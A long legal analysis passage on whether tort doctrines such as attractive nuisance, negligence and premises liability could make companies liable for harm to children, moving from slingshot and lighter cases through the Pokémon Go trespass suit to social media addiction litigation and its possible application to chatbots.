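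Royal argued that selling slingshots directly to children is negligent. He did not claim that the slingshot was defective, and it had worked properly. The trial judge ended the case after hearing his evidence, and an appeals court agreed. In *Moning v. Alfono* (1977), three of the five Michigan Supreme Court justices who took part ordered a new trial.

Justice Levin's majority opinion distinguishes duty from breach. Duty is the question of whether a company owes someone any care at all, and judges decide it. Levin thought it was settled that sellers of a product owe care to everyone its use foreseeably affects, including bystanders. Whether reasonable care rules out selling slingshots to children is a question of breach, and a jury decides it unless all reasonable people would agree on the answer or some overriding public policy settles it. The distinction matters a great deal in practice,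 because a company that wins on duty never faces a jury.

Foreseeability was easy to establish, because the companies could expect children to shoot pellets and a pellet to hit somebody within range. Selling Joseph a slingshot was risky because he might do exactly that, so Levin rejected the idea that Joseph's shot was an intervening act that relieved the companies of responsibility for the injury.

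Attractive nuisance has only a small part in the opinion. Levin relied more on negligent entrustment, which makes a person liable for supplying an object to someone who is likely, because of youth or inexperience, to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The dissenters thought that this rule required the supplier to know something about the particular child. Levin pointed out that under attractive nuisance, a landowner can be liable without knowing that the individual child is incompetent, because the doctrine rests on what children are generally like.

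Levin went further in one respect than section 339, which does not protect children who understand the danger. He thought that selling slingshots to children could be unreasonable even if the buyer understood the risk and was skilled with one, because children may ignore a risk they understand out of "immaturity of judgment, exuberance of spirit, or sheer bravado". His view is much more favorable to teenagers, who often know that something is dangerous and do it anyway.

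Levin then compared the risk with the usefulness of selling slingshots to children. Hospital emergency rooms had treated an estimated 471 injuries from slingshots and similar toys in about a year, and all but two were head or eye injuries to children under fifteen. North Carolina and Mississippi prohibited sales to minors, which suggested that many people saw little value in letting children buy slingshots themselves. The companies could also have chosen the safer option of selling only to adults and letting parents decide. Bicycles injure children too, but Levin saw no comparable debate over whether children should be able to buy them.

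Justice Fitzgerald, joined by Justice Coleman, dissented. He thought the majority was doing the legislature's job by deciding whether companies should sell a toy that anyone can make from a branch and a piece of inner tube. Two earlier decisions supported him. The Illinois Supreme Court had rejected a claim against a wholesaler of darts, and in 1976 a California appeals court had rejected a claim over another ten-cent slingshot, objecting that the plaintiff wanted judges to ban the toy.

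Levin answered that ruling for the companies would also be a value judgment, because it would place children's access to slingshots above the safety of the people they might hit. That seems correct, but leaving the matter to juries still raises concerns. Levin conceded that different juries would reach different results in cases that looked identical, so a company could not know in advance whether its marketing was lawful.

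*Moning* is still law, and plaintiffs cite it, but its broad account of duty is somewhat dated. According to an article from the State Bar of Michigan, lawyers who came of age in the 2000s and 2010s hardly recognize it as a definition of legal duty. In July 2024, a Michigan judge found a negligence claim against a company called JSD analogous to *Moning*. JSD (2024) asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the decision imposes a special duty only on companies that market "directly to children". On that reading, *Moning* would help plaintiffs much less against a company whose product is for everyone.

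### How courts weigh risk against utility

Disposable cigarette lighters raise that problem because their makers design and sell them for adults. Early one morning in October 1985, three-year-old Kenneth Hempstead took a BIC lighter from his stepfather's pants pocket and set fire to the bedding of his eleven-month-old brother, Zachary Griggs, who was seriously injured. The family sued BIC for failing to make the lighter childproof. In *Griggs v. Bic Corporation* (1992), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to predict how Pennsylvania's supreme court would rule on their claim.

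The judges rejected the strict liability claim. Pennsylvania treated a product as defective only if it was unsafe for its intended use, which they took to mean use by its intended users. Toddlers were not intended users, so the lighter was not legally defective, even if the fire was predictable.

The negligence claim required proof of fault, but it survived because negligence law protected anyone BIC could foresee putting at unreasonable risk. Negligence may also be simpler for a family suing a chatbot company, because it depends less on whether software is a "product", which companies dispute.

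BIC conceded for the purposes of its motion that it could foresee children playing with lighters and that a childproof design was feasible. The Third Circuit applied a risk-utility test to the remaining question of whether the risk was unreasonable.

The test starts with how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, and how much society values what is at stake. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that children playing with lighters started home fires that killed an average of 120 people a year between 1980 and 1985 and injured at least 750. It put the annual cost at $300 million to $375 million, or 60 to 75 cents for every lighter sold. These figures imply sales of about 500 million lighters a year, or roughly one death for every four million sold. That risk is tiny, but the graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before a company must take precautions, and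 the judges thought this harm was likely enough.

The only opposing interest the judges could identify, in favor of leaving the design alone, was BIC's costs and economic health. They did not dismiss it, since a healthy manufacturer employs people, pays taxes and supplies something useful.

The next part of the test concerns alternatives. If a childproof lighter would still work and sell, customers would presumably pay for the change and the company would lose little. The argument for requiring the change would be much weaker if it ruined the lighter or priced it out of the market. The average lighter cost less than a dollar, and the fires did almost as much damage in dollars as the lighters brought in. On the Commission's numbers, even a mechanism that prevented half of the losses would have been worth about 30 cents a lighter.

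The judges thought the risk might well outweigh BIC's reasons for omitting the safeguard, and they sent the case back. The family still had to prove that a childproof design would have stopped Kenneth. BIC could blame the parents, who knew he had tried to light matches or a lighter twice in the previous six months. His mother had also seen the warning on the packaging. A jury would have to decide whether their carelessness was so extraordinary that BIC should not be liable for the fire.

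Pennsylvania's supreme court later heard a similar case, in which a two-year-old pulled his mother's purse off the refrigerator, took out a Cricket lighter and started a fatal fire. Chief Justice Cappy announced a mixed result for the manufacturers, but the negligence claim again survived. The case-summary site law.co reports that the court found a jury should decide whether the manufacturers owed a duty of reasonable care.

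### Products for adults that reach children

In *Hernandez v. Tokai Corp.* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court dealt more fully with the defense that a product is only for adults. Rita Emeterio bought disposable lighters for her bar. She knew child-resistant models existed and chose not to buy them. Her daughter, Gloria Hernandez, took some for her own use and kept one in a purse on the top shelf of a closet. In April 1995, five-year-old Daphne got the lighter down and started a fire that severely burned her two-year-old brother, Ruben.

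Tokai, the manufacturer, argued that it had no duty to protect children from an obvious danger in a household tool for adults. A federal trial judge agreed. The federal appeals court then asked the Texas court whether state law allowed this kind of design-defect claim.

The court answered that it might. Unlike Pennsylvania, Texas used a risk-utility test for strict liability. The test considered how useful the product was compared with its danger, whether a safer substitute was available, whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or adding much cost, how aware of the danger the user was likely to be, and what ordinary consumers expect. A Texas statute also required the family to prove that a safer design was feasible and would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness.

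A claim could still succeed over a lighter intended for adults, but the intended user affected which benefits and risks counted. The relevant benefit was the lighter's usefulness to adults, some of whom simply preferred the ordinary kind. Tokai also said that people with weak or stiff hands could not work child-resistant lighters, which Hernandez disputed. No one disputed that a lighter is dangerous in a small child's hands. The relevant risk was that adults would let children get hold of one. The Texas Supreme Court thought this would be rare relative to the number of lighters sold, but would almost certainly happen sometimes and could be disastrous.

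The Texas judges quoted one of their own cases about land to explain why manufacturers don't have to make everything childproof. A child can choke on a green apple or poke himself in the eye with a stick, so a possessor who had to make his land completely safe for children might have to strip it to bare earth. The judges applied the same reasoning to hammers, knives and ladders. They also worried that chemistry sets for teenagers and nail guns for experienced carpenters would be much less useful if manufacturers had to design them for the least capable person who might pick them up.

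So in both product law and the land cases, a defendant who can foresee that children will encounter a danger and has a cheap safeguard may have to use it, but the mere possibility that a child will get hurt is not enough for liability. The lighter cases do not depend on trespass or possession of land. They also do not require the child to be too young to understand the danger, although what users know about it still affects whether the design was reasonable.

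Other courts disagreed about lighters, and the outcome often depended on which test they used. According to the Texas opinion, courts that asked only whether a product met consumers' expectations mostly ruled for the manufacturers, since the lighters worked as adult buyers expected. Courts that weighed risk against utility mostly sent the question to a jury. Some courts made an exception for "simple tools" with obvious dangers, an exception the Texas judges rejected as unhelpful. In 1991 the Sixth Circuit, applying Kentucky law, found no duty to make lighters child-resistant. A Michigan appeals court also found no duty, despite *Moning*, and a later panel of that court followed the ruling only because it had to.

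In *The Kroger Co. v. Robins* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court also rejected retailers' argument that they owed no duty because lighters are for adults. A three-year-old had found a lighter in his parents' van and burned himself severely. The court did not decide whether the lighter was unreasonably dangerous, since the retailers had not addressed the risk-utility test. *Hernandez* was also only a partial victory. The Fifth Circuit, the federal court that had asked the question, set aside the judgment for Tokai and returned the case to the trial court.

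The age range printed on a children's product doesn't always settle who its intended users are, either. LexPlug's *Metzgar v. Playskool, Inc*, a brief of a 1994 Third Circuit decision, concerns wooden blocks in a box marked for ages one and a half to five. The judges held that a child slightly younger than that could still be an intended user. That is a much smaller step than treating a three-year-old as the intended user of a cigarette lighter.

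By the time of the Texas decision, federal regulators had largely resolved the question for new lighters. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the manufacture and import of disposable lighters without child-resistant mechanisms after July 12, 1994. The ban removed the choice Emeterio had made for her bar, but people still had older lighters at home.

Such standards can also protect manufacturers. Under a Michigan statute, a manufacturer that complied with federal safety standards can now be presumed not liable, as the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) notes in its account of a suit against Ford. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption, but has to argue that the product was unreasonably dangerous even though it met the government's requirements.

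## Pokémon Go and the proposal to treat online platforms as premises

The slingshot and lighter cases avoid the land requirement by using other parts of tort law. A family suing over an online service could instead try to meet it by arguing that the service is a place and that the company possesses it. The argument has some force because possession depends on control, and a company controls its virtual world more completely than any railroad controlled its yard. It can change the layout overnight, record what visitors do and shut anyone out. But a virtual world is not land, and a court would have to decide whether that matters.

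*In re Pokémon Go Nuisance Litigation*, a class action in a federal court in San Francisco, raised a similar question. Landowners sued Niantic, the mobile game's developer, over virtual objects it had placed on their property.

### Virtual objects on real property

Niantic released Pokémon Go in the United States on July 6, 2016. Players walk around using a map of their real surroundings on their phones. When they get close to the coordinates Niantic has assigned to a creature, the phone shows the creature over the camera image, and they can try to catch it. Niantic also designated real locations as "Pokéstops", where players collect useful items, or "gyms", where they fight virtual battles. Players have to go to these locations in person.

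Some Pokéstops and gyms were on private property or right next to it, and Niantic had not asked the owners. Pomerantz LLP's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2017), filed for the landowners, describes a Massachusetts home that became a gym and had more than 15 uninvited visitors within a few hours. Niantic had put three Pokéstops inside the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Melissa Perez, a Californian, alleged that Niantic had made her swimming pool a Pokéstop or a gym and that players had damaged her lawn and fence.

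The owners claimed private nuisance, which protects a person's use and enjoyment of their land, and trespass. They had two theories of trespass. The bolder theory was that the virtual creatures, Pokéstops and gyms were "things" that Niantic had caused to enter the land. The more conventional one was that Niantic had induced players to enter by rewarding them for it.

The owners wanted the judge to order Niantic to remove every Pokéstop and gym within 100 meters of private property unless the owner had agreed to it. They estimated that this would cost the company at least $8.48 million, or 2 percent of a year's American revenue from the game. (They had a reason not to estimate low, since they needed more than $5 million at stake to stay in federal court.)

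Niantic asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Mondaq's *Pokémon Go Producers Attacked by Strange Plaintiff Beasts*, the company argued that virtual objects do not enter anyone's land, that players had to promise not to trespass before they could play, and that it was not the legal cause of what players chose to do. It also warned that the owners' approach would expose countless other online services to lawsuits.

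Judge James Donato refused to dismiss the case on March 29, 2018. "Novel and open issues cut strongly against dismissal," he said, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Pokemon Go Virtual Trespassing Class Action Continues*. He ruled orally, and Mealey's (2018) describes the written record as a minute order, a short entry in the court's file, so the decision gives later courts very little reasoning to follow. Donato said that the newness of the question was not a good enough reason to end the case, but he did not say that a virtual object can trespass.

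### A settlement that left the question open

The parties agreed to settle before anyone answered it. Pomerantz LLP's *Plaintiffs' Motion in Support of Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2019) sets out the terms the two sides first proposed, which would last three years. Niantic would aim to resolve 95 percent of complaints within 15 days. If the owner of a single-family home complained about a Pokéstop or gym on the property or within 40 meters of it, Niantic would remove it. The company would also try not to put new ones on such property. Its staff or contractors would check a sample of proposed locations, and parks could limit the hours when players could use the ones there. Niantic would also pay for an independent audit of how it handled complaints.

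The owners had wanted Niantic to ask permission first, but they mainly got a better complaints procedure. JIPEL's *Pokémon Go's Virtual Trespass Suit Reaches Settlement Agreement* notes that the proposal did not mention moving the creatures themselves, so they could presumably still appear in people's yards.

The parties amended the agreement in April, and Donato gave it final approval on August 30, 2019, and awarded $4 million in fees and costs, according to Mealey's (2019). Niantic admitted no liability. Class members received no damages under the settlement but kept the right to sue for them individually.

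*When Worlds Collide* (Silvia and Carr, 2020) calls this a landmark settlement and suggests that it may set the standard for what people can expect from developers of similar games. That seems generous, since the agreement was temporary, covered one company, and for the most part required only "commercially reasonable efforts". The owners' own lawyers told the judge that no court had tested virtual trespass. The two sides still disagreed about whether the owners had to prove that Niantic was substantially certain players would trespass, or only that it had encouraged them to.

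The settlement is more useful as evidence of what a company can do. Niantic was prepared to take down a location within five business days of agreeing to remove it. In an attractive nuisance case, that would bear on the burden of removing the danger. The agreed warnings, which asked players to be courteous, are less impressive. According to JIPEL, warnings are unlikely to have much effect on a game played by so many children and teenagers.

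### If a child had fallen into the pool

The landowners complained about damage, noise and crowds, and none sued over an injured child. But suppose a six-year-old had followed a creature into Melissa Perez's yard and fallen into her pool. Perez would be the possessor. Under section 339, the Restatement's five-part test, the child's family would have to show that Perez had reason to expect children there, and she could not have known from looking at her yard that it was now part of a game. Rossow (2017), in *Gotta Catch . . . a Lawsuit?*, asks how often a property owner would have to check the app for new creatures. It would be unreasonable to make Perez check at all, at least until strangers started turning up.

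Niantic knew where the gym was and could have removed it, but it did not possess the pool. Its position would therefore resemble that of the Chicago lumber company, which had no landowner's immunity. The family would have a decent argument that Niantic also owed the child ordinary care, and they would not need the attractive nuisance doctrine to make it.

Their argument would be stronger because Niantic sold its ability to bring people to a location, so it could hardly say that it did not expect visitors. Harvard Law School's *Pokémon Go Class Action Settles as Augmented Reality Legal Questions Remain* (2019) reports that businesses paid up to 50 cents for each visitor the game attracted and that it had sent more than 500 million visitors to sponsored locations.

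Rossow, an Ohio technology lawyer, claims in a heading that the developers "have created liability" under the attractive nuisance doctrine, but he is much more doubtful in the text below it. He notes that children were getting their first smartphones at about age ten and that some players had reportedly wandered into hazardous places such as construction sites. Even so, he thinks holding the developers liable would be "a bit of a stretch", because people choose how to use the game. He adds that Niantic's disclaimers about injury and death suggest the company foresaw the problem.

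His point about free choice is a good answer to an adult who walks off a cliff while looking at a phone, but not to a claim about a small child. Attractive nuisance exists because young children cannot make that kind of choice sensibly.

In the student note *Gotta Catch 'Em All!*, Pevey also sides with Niantic, arguing that trespass requires a physical entry and that players had accepted a binding user agreement. The first argument seems right for the virtual objects, but the players did enter physically. The second may settle disputes between Niantic and its players, but the neighbors had not accepted the agreement.

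In all of these examples, the danger is on real land that belongs to someone else. A chatbot does not usually send a child anywhere, so attractive nuisance in its traditional form would apply only if the service itself counted as the premises.

### Putnam and Martin's argument

In *Everything New is Old Again*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Putnam and Martin (2025) argue that courts should apply premises liability to the "metaverse". Premises liability is the branch of negligence law that covers what possessors of property owe to the people on it. By "metaverse" they mean shared virtual worlds that people mostly enter through immersive equipment such as headsets.

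Putnam and Martin are mainly concerned with harm by other users, such as harassment, extortion and the sexual exploitation of children. The person responsible is often impossible to find, because platforms grow by letting anyone open an account quickly and anonymously. They call this the "veil of scale". Neither the police nor a victim's lawyer can get through it, which leaves the platform as the only realistic defendant.

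The law does not usually make one person responsible for another's crimes, but premises liability has well-developed exceptions. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a tenant was assaulted in the common hallway of her building after a series of crimes there. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the landlord had a duty to take protective measures, since only the landlord could secure the shared parts of the building. Innkeepers had long owed their guests a similar duty. Putnam and Martin think a platform resembles an inn because it invites users in, makes money from their presence, and only it can watch over the whole space.

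Attractive nuisance is relevant because many of the children on these platforms are not supposed to be there. Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook all exclude children under 13 in their terms of service. Yet a 2021 survey that Putnam and Martin cite found that 13 percent of American children aged eight to twelve, or 2.6 million, had used Snapchat, 10 percent had used Instagram, and 8 percent had used Facebook. In the same year, researchers found minors on 66 of 100 five-minute visits to Meta's virtual world, Horizon Worlds, which was nominally closed to anyone under 18.

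These numbers are good evidence of foreseeability, and they make the comparison with land much closer. A minimum age in the terms of service is like a "no trespassing" sign that the owner knows children ignore. A 12-year-old who gives a false date of birth is also more like a trespasser than a 15-year-old whom the company welcomes. But the figures are about social media in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A family suing a chatbot company would need evidence about that company's own users.

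Putnam and Martin next argue that platforms in the metaverse should be responsible for what they should have known. A shopkeeper has to inspect the shop and is responsible for dangers that a reasonable inspection would have found. When judges decide whether Section 230, the federal statute on content that others supply, protects a platform, they have often asked what the platform actually knew. Putnam and Martin think that this rewards ignorance. They cite Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director, who returned to the company in 2019 and found that it had dismantled safety and reporting tools on Instagram.

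The proposal would not make platforms liable for everything that goes wrong. Courts would weigh how foreseeable and serious the harm was against the cost of preventing it, so an expensive precaution would need a stronger justification than a cheap one. A platform would escape liability if it followed the industry's standard safety measures and had not refused any affordable measure that would significantly reduce the harm.

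The second half of that test matters more. If every platform lets people open anonymous accounts in a minute, a company that does the same meets the industry standard but protects nobody. As in the Nebraska turntable case, industry practice should be evidence but not a complete defense. Putnam and Martin also say companies should be confident of meeting their standard, which is a little hard to reconcile with their complaint that platforms invest too little in safety.

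### Objections to treating a service as land

One objection is that virtual worlds are basically computer games, that their administrators should punish misconduct, and that criminal law should apply only when the harm extends outside the game. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued this in 2008. Putnam and Martin quote him and reply that the harm already extends outside the game, which is plainly true when someone extorts a child through a headset.

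Defenders of Section 230 raise a harder problem, which they call the moderator's dilemma. If a company becomes liable once it knows about harmful material, it has a reason to stop looking for it. A "should have known" standard reduces this incentive, because a company can be liable even if it doesn't look, but does not remove it, because the company's own safety research can still become evidence against it.

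Courts have applied trespass law to computers since the 1990s, but Putnam and Martin note that scholars still disagree about whether land or movable property is the better model for a computer system. The choice would matter because section 339 covers only land.

Perhaps the strongest objection is that land law protects possessors as well as visitors. In the many states that keep the old visitor categories, a company that persuaded a court to treat its service as land could argue that a child who lied about her age was a trespasser and that it owed her very little. She would then have to meet all five parts of section 339, including physical harm, which much of the abuse Putnam and Martin describe would not satisfy. Putnam and Martin leave the visitor categories for later work and say that the case for liability is strong whichever one applies. That seems too confident, given how the comparison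 with land worked against the injured girl in the Maine trailer case.

### When the danger is the operator's own system

Putnam and Martin do not address online services outside immersive worlds, so a chatbot that exchanges text with one person is well beyond what they claim. Such a chatbot has no shared space and no other visitors. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot, which presents itself as a friend or partner, may feel that they are visiting a person, but they are unlikely to think of the chat as a place.

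The bigger difference is that the harm comes from the company's own product, not another user. This removes much of the reason for using premises liability. Its rules about crimes by strangers help a victim when the stranger has disappeared, but a family suing over a chatbot knows which company made it. Ordinary negligence and product liability already deal with harm from a company's own product. Putnam and Martin themselves observe that product claims against online services have done best where no third party was involved. Their example is a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged young people to drive at more than 100 miles an hour.

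But the same difference makes attractive nuisance itself a better fit. The traditional cases involve turntables and pools, so Putnam and Martin have to stretch the doctrine to cover predators who gather where children are. A chatbot is more like a turntable, because the company built it, put it where children could reach it and keeps it running. No criminal comes between the company's conduct and the injury, although a court would still have to consider the child's own part in the conversation.

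The arguments about control and knowledge are also stronger for chatbots. A chatbot company can change how its own system behaves, whereas the operator of a virtual world has to police millions of strangers. If the company keeps records of conversations, it may also have better evidence of what is going wrong than a landlord has of hazards in a hallway. The company can fairly say that it does not write each reply and cannot predict them all. Under a "should have known" standard, though, it would have to explain why reasonable testing would not have revealed a harmful pattern.

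The burden of a fix is harder to judge. Removing a predator from a virtual world takes nothing away from honest users, but making a chatbot less absorbing might take away something that many adults like about it. Child-resistant lighters raised the same difficulty. A company could reduce the loss to adults by changing the product only for children, if it could tell which users were children.

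## Social media addiction suits: from the Rodriguez complaint to the K.G.M. verdict

At least one family has accused an online service of being an attractive nuisance. In January 2022, Tammy Rodriguez of Enfield, Connecticut, sued Meta and Snap, the owners of Instagram and Snapchat, in a federal court in San Francisco. Her daughter Selena had died by suicide the previous July, aged eleven. Anderson and Bergman's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2022), written by the family's lawyers, alleges that Selena had been addicted to both apps for about two years. According to the complaint, she ran away to get online elsewhere when her mother confiscated her devices, and a therapist who evaluated her said she had never seen a patient so addicted to social media.

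The complaint uses the phrase "attractive nuisance" three times, each time as part of its negligence theory rather than as a separate claim. It first alleges that the companies "intentionally created an attractive nuisance to young children" on digital premises they owned and controlled. It later alleges that they designed the apps to be attractive nuisances but did not take the ordinary care they owed to "underage business invitees". Finally, it explains that the phrase describes a platform that is both attractive and harmful to children.

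That explanation differs from the legal test in section 339 of the Restatement, which has five parts and does not require attraction. The negligence count neither cites section 339 nor works through its conditions. Calling Selena an invitee also weakens the argument, because an invitee does not need an exception for trespassing children. The doctrine would have been more useful if the lawyers had argued that Selena, who was two years below Instagram's minimum age, was something like a trespasser under the company's own terms, and that the company knew children like her used the app anyway. They could have supported this argument with their own allegation that both companies knew large numbers of children under 13 used the apps.

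Their argument that Meta possesses premises is weak. They said Meta had acknowledged being a "digital premises owner" by renaming itself after the metaverse. But a company doesn't concede anything about property law by choosing a brand name, and the argument doesn't apply to Snap, which had not changed its name.

The complaint's factual allegations fit the five parts of section 339 better than its label does. The lawyers alleged that the brain regions that evaluate risk and control impulses are still developing in adolescents, which bears on whether a child could judge the danger. They also alleged that the companies could check ages and report screen time to parents at negligible cost. Finally, they alleged that Selena's mental harm led to physical injury and death, which matters because section 339 covers only physical harm.

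### How the phrase dropped out

Hundreds of similar suits followed. The federal ones went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in northern California as a multidistrict litigation, which puts related suits from around the country before one judge for the early stages. A parallel group in the California state courts went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. In both courts the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote a master complaint, and each family could adopt its allegations by filing a short form with its own facts.

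The negligence counts in the federal version, *Plaintiffs' Amended Master Complaint (Personal Injury)* (2023), do not mention attractive nuisance. The plaintiffs mostly argued that the apps were defective products. They added an ordinary negligence count "in the alternative on a non-product theory", in case the judge decided that an app is not a product.

The state version, Panish, Ravipudi and Creed's *Master Complaint (Personal Injury)*, never uses the phrase, but it still describes the platforms as property that the companies had made available to the public. It accuses the companies of carelessness in the "management of their property", wording from the California Civil Code section on ordinary care, and argues that they, like other businesses, must protect their customers from dangers they know about.

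The lawyers did not explain why they dropped the attractive nuisance label, but it probably would not have helped them much. California had abolished the immunity that attractive nuisance is an exception to, and families from many states would have faced different versions of the rule. The lawyers kept the reasoning behind the doctrine. Panish, Ravipudi and Creed allege that each company should have known that ordinary young users would not realize the risk of compulsive use, and that the companies owed young people extra care because they are less able to make responsible decisions about how much to use the platforms.

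### Section 230 and the attack on design

Before their claims could reach a jury, the families had to get past Section 230, the federal statute that limits online services' liability for content that others supply. Congress passed it partly to override a New York decision that had held an internet service responsible for offensive messages because it deleted some and not others. That decision left a service that tried to clean up its message boards worse off than one that did nothing.

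So if a stranger posts something on Instagram that harms a child, the child's family generally cannot sue Meta for displaying the post or failing to take it down. But the statute does not block every claim in which someone else's post played a part. In one federal appeal, a woman who had put her profile on a website said the company knew rapists were using the site to find victims. The court let her sue for failure to warn, a duty the company could have met by passing on what it knew, without removing anyone's profile.

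*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) applied similar reasoning to design. Snapchat had a filter that showed the user's speed, and the app rewarded users with trophies and other prizes without telling them in advance how to earn them. The parents of two boys who died in a car crash claimed that this combination had encouraged the boys to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not protect Snap because the parents were suing over Snap's own design, and Snap could have made the app safer without changing any user's messages.

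*Lemmon* was an easy case in one respect, because Snap had built the filter itself and it could endanger people who never saw another user's post. A social media feed is a harder case because the company designs it, but it consists of other people's posts, and stopping it after twenty minutes means publishing fewer of them.

Gonzalez Rogers faced this problem in November 2023, when the companies asked her to dismiss the families' main claims. They wanted her to rule that the platforms as a whole were not products, and the families wanted the opposite. She thought both positions were too general, so she considered for each feature whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protected it and whether it was enough like a physical product for product liability law to apply.

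Several claims survived because the companies could fix the alleged defect without changing what they published. They included claims about weak age checks, poor parental controls, a lack of tools for users to limit their own time, obstacles to deleting an account, and filters that alter a person's appearance. According to JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023), the judge found that the companies owed users a duty because they make products.

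The judge ruled that Section 230 blocked the product-defect claims about endless feeds, recommendation algorithms that promote addictive use, and the failure to shut young users out at night. She reasoned that fixing these would require the companies to change how they published other people's posts. She also ruled that the First Amendment protected the timing of notifications about the companies' own content. But she allowed the families to argue that the companies should have warned users about known risks, because a warning does not require a company to change what it publishes or how.

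These distinctions are defensible under the statute, but the result is odd. The families can challenge the weak age check that let an eleven-year-old in but not the endless feed that they say made it dangerous for her to be there, which is a bit like letting Henry Stout complain about the missing fence but not the turntable.

A chatbot company would probably have more trouble using Section 230 this way, because the statute covers information that someone else provides and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. The company could still raise the speech objection, as the companies did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

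### The California ruling on negligence

Kuhl had reached a different result in the state cases a month earlier, ruling that the platforms are not products, and her decision turned out to matter more. Product liability developed for mass-produced goods that are the same for every buyer, and she thought it fitted badly with software that adapts to each user's behavior to keep that person watching. A jury can more easily say what ordinary people expect from a lawn mower than from a social media site, which a grandmother may use to see pictures of her grandchildren and a business may use to find customers.

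Her reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a chatbot, which writes a different reply to each user. The other side can fairly answer, as the master complaint does, that the company builds one system and every user gets it. Gonzalez Rogers's approach also shows that a court can treat a single function, such as a parental control, as a product without classifying the whole platform.

Kuhl did allow the claim of ordinary negligence. She started from the rule that everyone must take ordinary care in managing their property. One of her precedents involved Bird, an electric scooter rental company. A woman had tripped over a scooter's back wheel just after twilight. Bird could track its scooters through its app but had left this one where it should not have been, without proper lighting, and the appeal judges held that the company owed pedestrians a duty of care. That precedent is much better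 for plaintiffs than the Maine trailer case, where the court gave the owner of a movable object a landowner's protection.

She then asked whether there was any good reason to make an exception for social media, using the list of factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, the case about the cracked faucet handle. Foreseeability weighed heavily for the families, since they alleged that the companies had intended the heavy use and knew from their own research that it could harm children. Kuhl also rejected the idea that the harm did not count because the platforms had affected the children's minds and not their bodies. (The families had alleged physical injuries too, including long-term harm from eating disorders.)

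She did not need to decide whether the companies had a special relationship with young users that required extra protection, because the companies' own conduct had allegedly created the risk.

The two judges differed partly for procedural reasons. Under California's rules, a judge cannot dismiss part of a claim at this stage, so the whole claim goes ahead if some of the alleged facts support it. Kuhl therefore did not need to sort the features into permitted and forbidden groups, as Gonzalez Rogers did. She found that the families had adequately alleged harm from the design of the platforms rather than from the posts on them, and that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claim.

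The families then added a claim for negligent failure to warn. The companies objected that only makers of products or possessors of premises have to give warnings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Bid Gets Skeptical Judge Hearing*, Kuhl answered with the example of a dry cleaner, which provides a service but would still have to warn its customers about fumes. Her example is useful for chatbots because it avoids the argument over whether software is a product or premises. A company that knows of a danger its customers don't know about may have to warn them, even if it only provides a service.

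### Schools and public nuisance

School districts sued the same companies over the districts' own costs. They said compulsive use had forced them to hire counselors, discipline students, confiscate phones and rewrite lessons for children with shorter attention spans. Their federal complaint relied on negligence and public nuisance under the laws of nineteen states. They had a recent model in the suits that public bodies had brought on a similar basis against the e-cigarette company JUUL, which led to a settlement. Most of those cases ended without a decision on the merits.

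The companies argued that the schools' losses were too remote from their own conduct. In October 2024 Gonzalez Rogers mostly disagreed. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* describes negligence as a flexible way to address new means of causing harm and lets most of the negligence claim continue. But she applied the same Section 230 and First Amendment limits as before and excluded losses that depended on unforeseeable acts by third parties.

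The evidence that the schools cited would also help a family prove foreseeability. According to the judge's summary of the complaint, Meta's staff wrote that "winning schools is the way to win with teens" and discussed their ability to tell when teenagers opened Instagram at school. TikTok's staff acknowledged that the company sent notifications during the school day and sometimes until midnight. The Nebraska railroad lost its case partly because an employee had seen boys near the turntable, even though the railroad had not planned to attract more of them.

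In November 2024 Gonzalez Rogers also allowed most of the public nuisance claims, except those under the laws of Illinois, New Jersey, Rhode Island and South Carolina, according to Tech Policy Press. States disagree about what this tort covers, so the same conduct could be a public nuisance in Kentucky but not in Illinois.

Kuhl had already ruled against the school districts in the state litigation, upholding the companies' objections to the complaints before her in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants' Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024). The two judges agreed that children could sue for negligence over at least some of the companies' conduct, but disagreed about whether school districts could sue over its effect on their budgets.

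Neither result is strong evidence of how a family's suit would turn out, because a family has to prove what the platform did to a particular child, and a school can win a public nuisance suit without showing that.

### K.G.M.'s trial

The first jury to consider such proof heard the case of a young woman whom court papers call K.G.M. Her trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what the many similar suits might be worth. Snap and TikTok settled before it began, leaving Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, as the defendants.

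K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the trial, testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, The Washington Times (2026) reports. She blamed recommendation algorithms, beauty filters and push notifications for her anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. Gonzalez Rogers had largely barred the product-defect claims in federal court from relying on two of these features, recommendations and notifications. The choice of court may therefore have significantly affected what K.G.M.'s lawyers could argue.

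The companies mainly contested causation. Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties came from elsewhere in her life, including her home. This is a serious argument in any case of this kind, because no one can know how the child would have fared without the product. Anxiety and depression are common among teenagers and have many causes, and an unhappy child may use a phone more because she is unhappy.

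But she did not have to show that the apps were the only cause, or even the biggest one. Under California law, the defendant's negligence must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that its contribution was more than remote or trivial. A troubled home does not defeat a claim if the apps made things significantly worse. A child who merely had an account would not meet that standard, but jurors have a lot of discretion in applying it.

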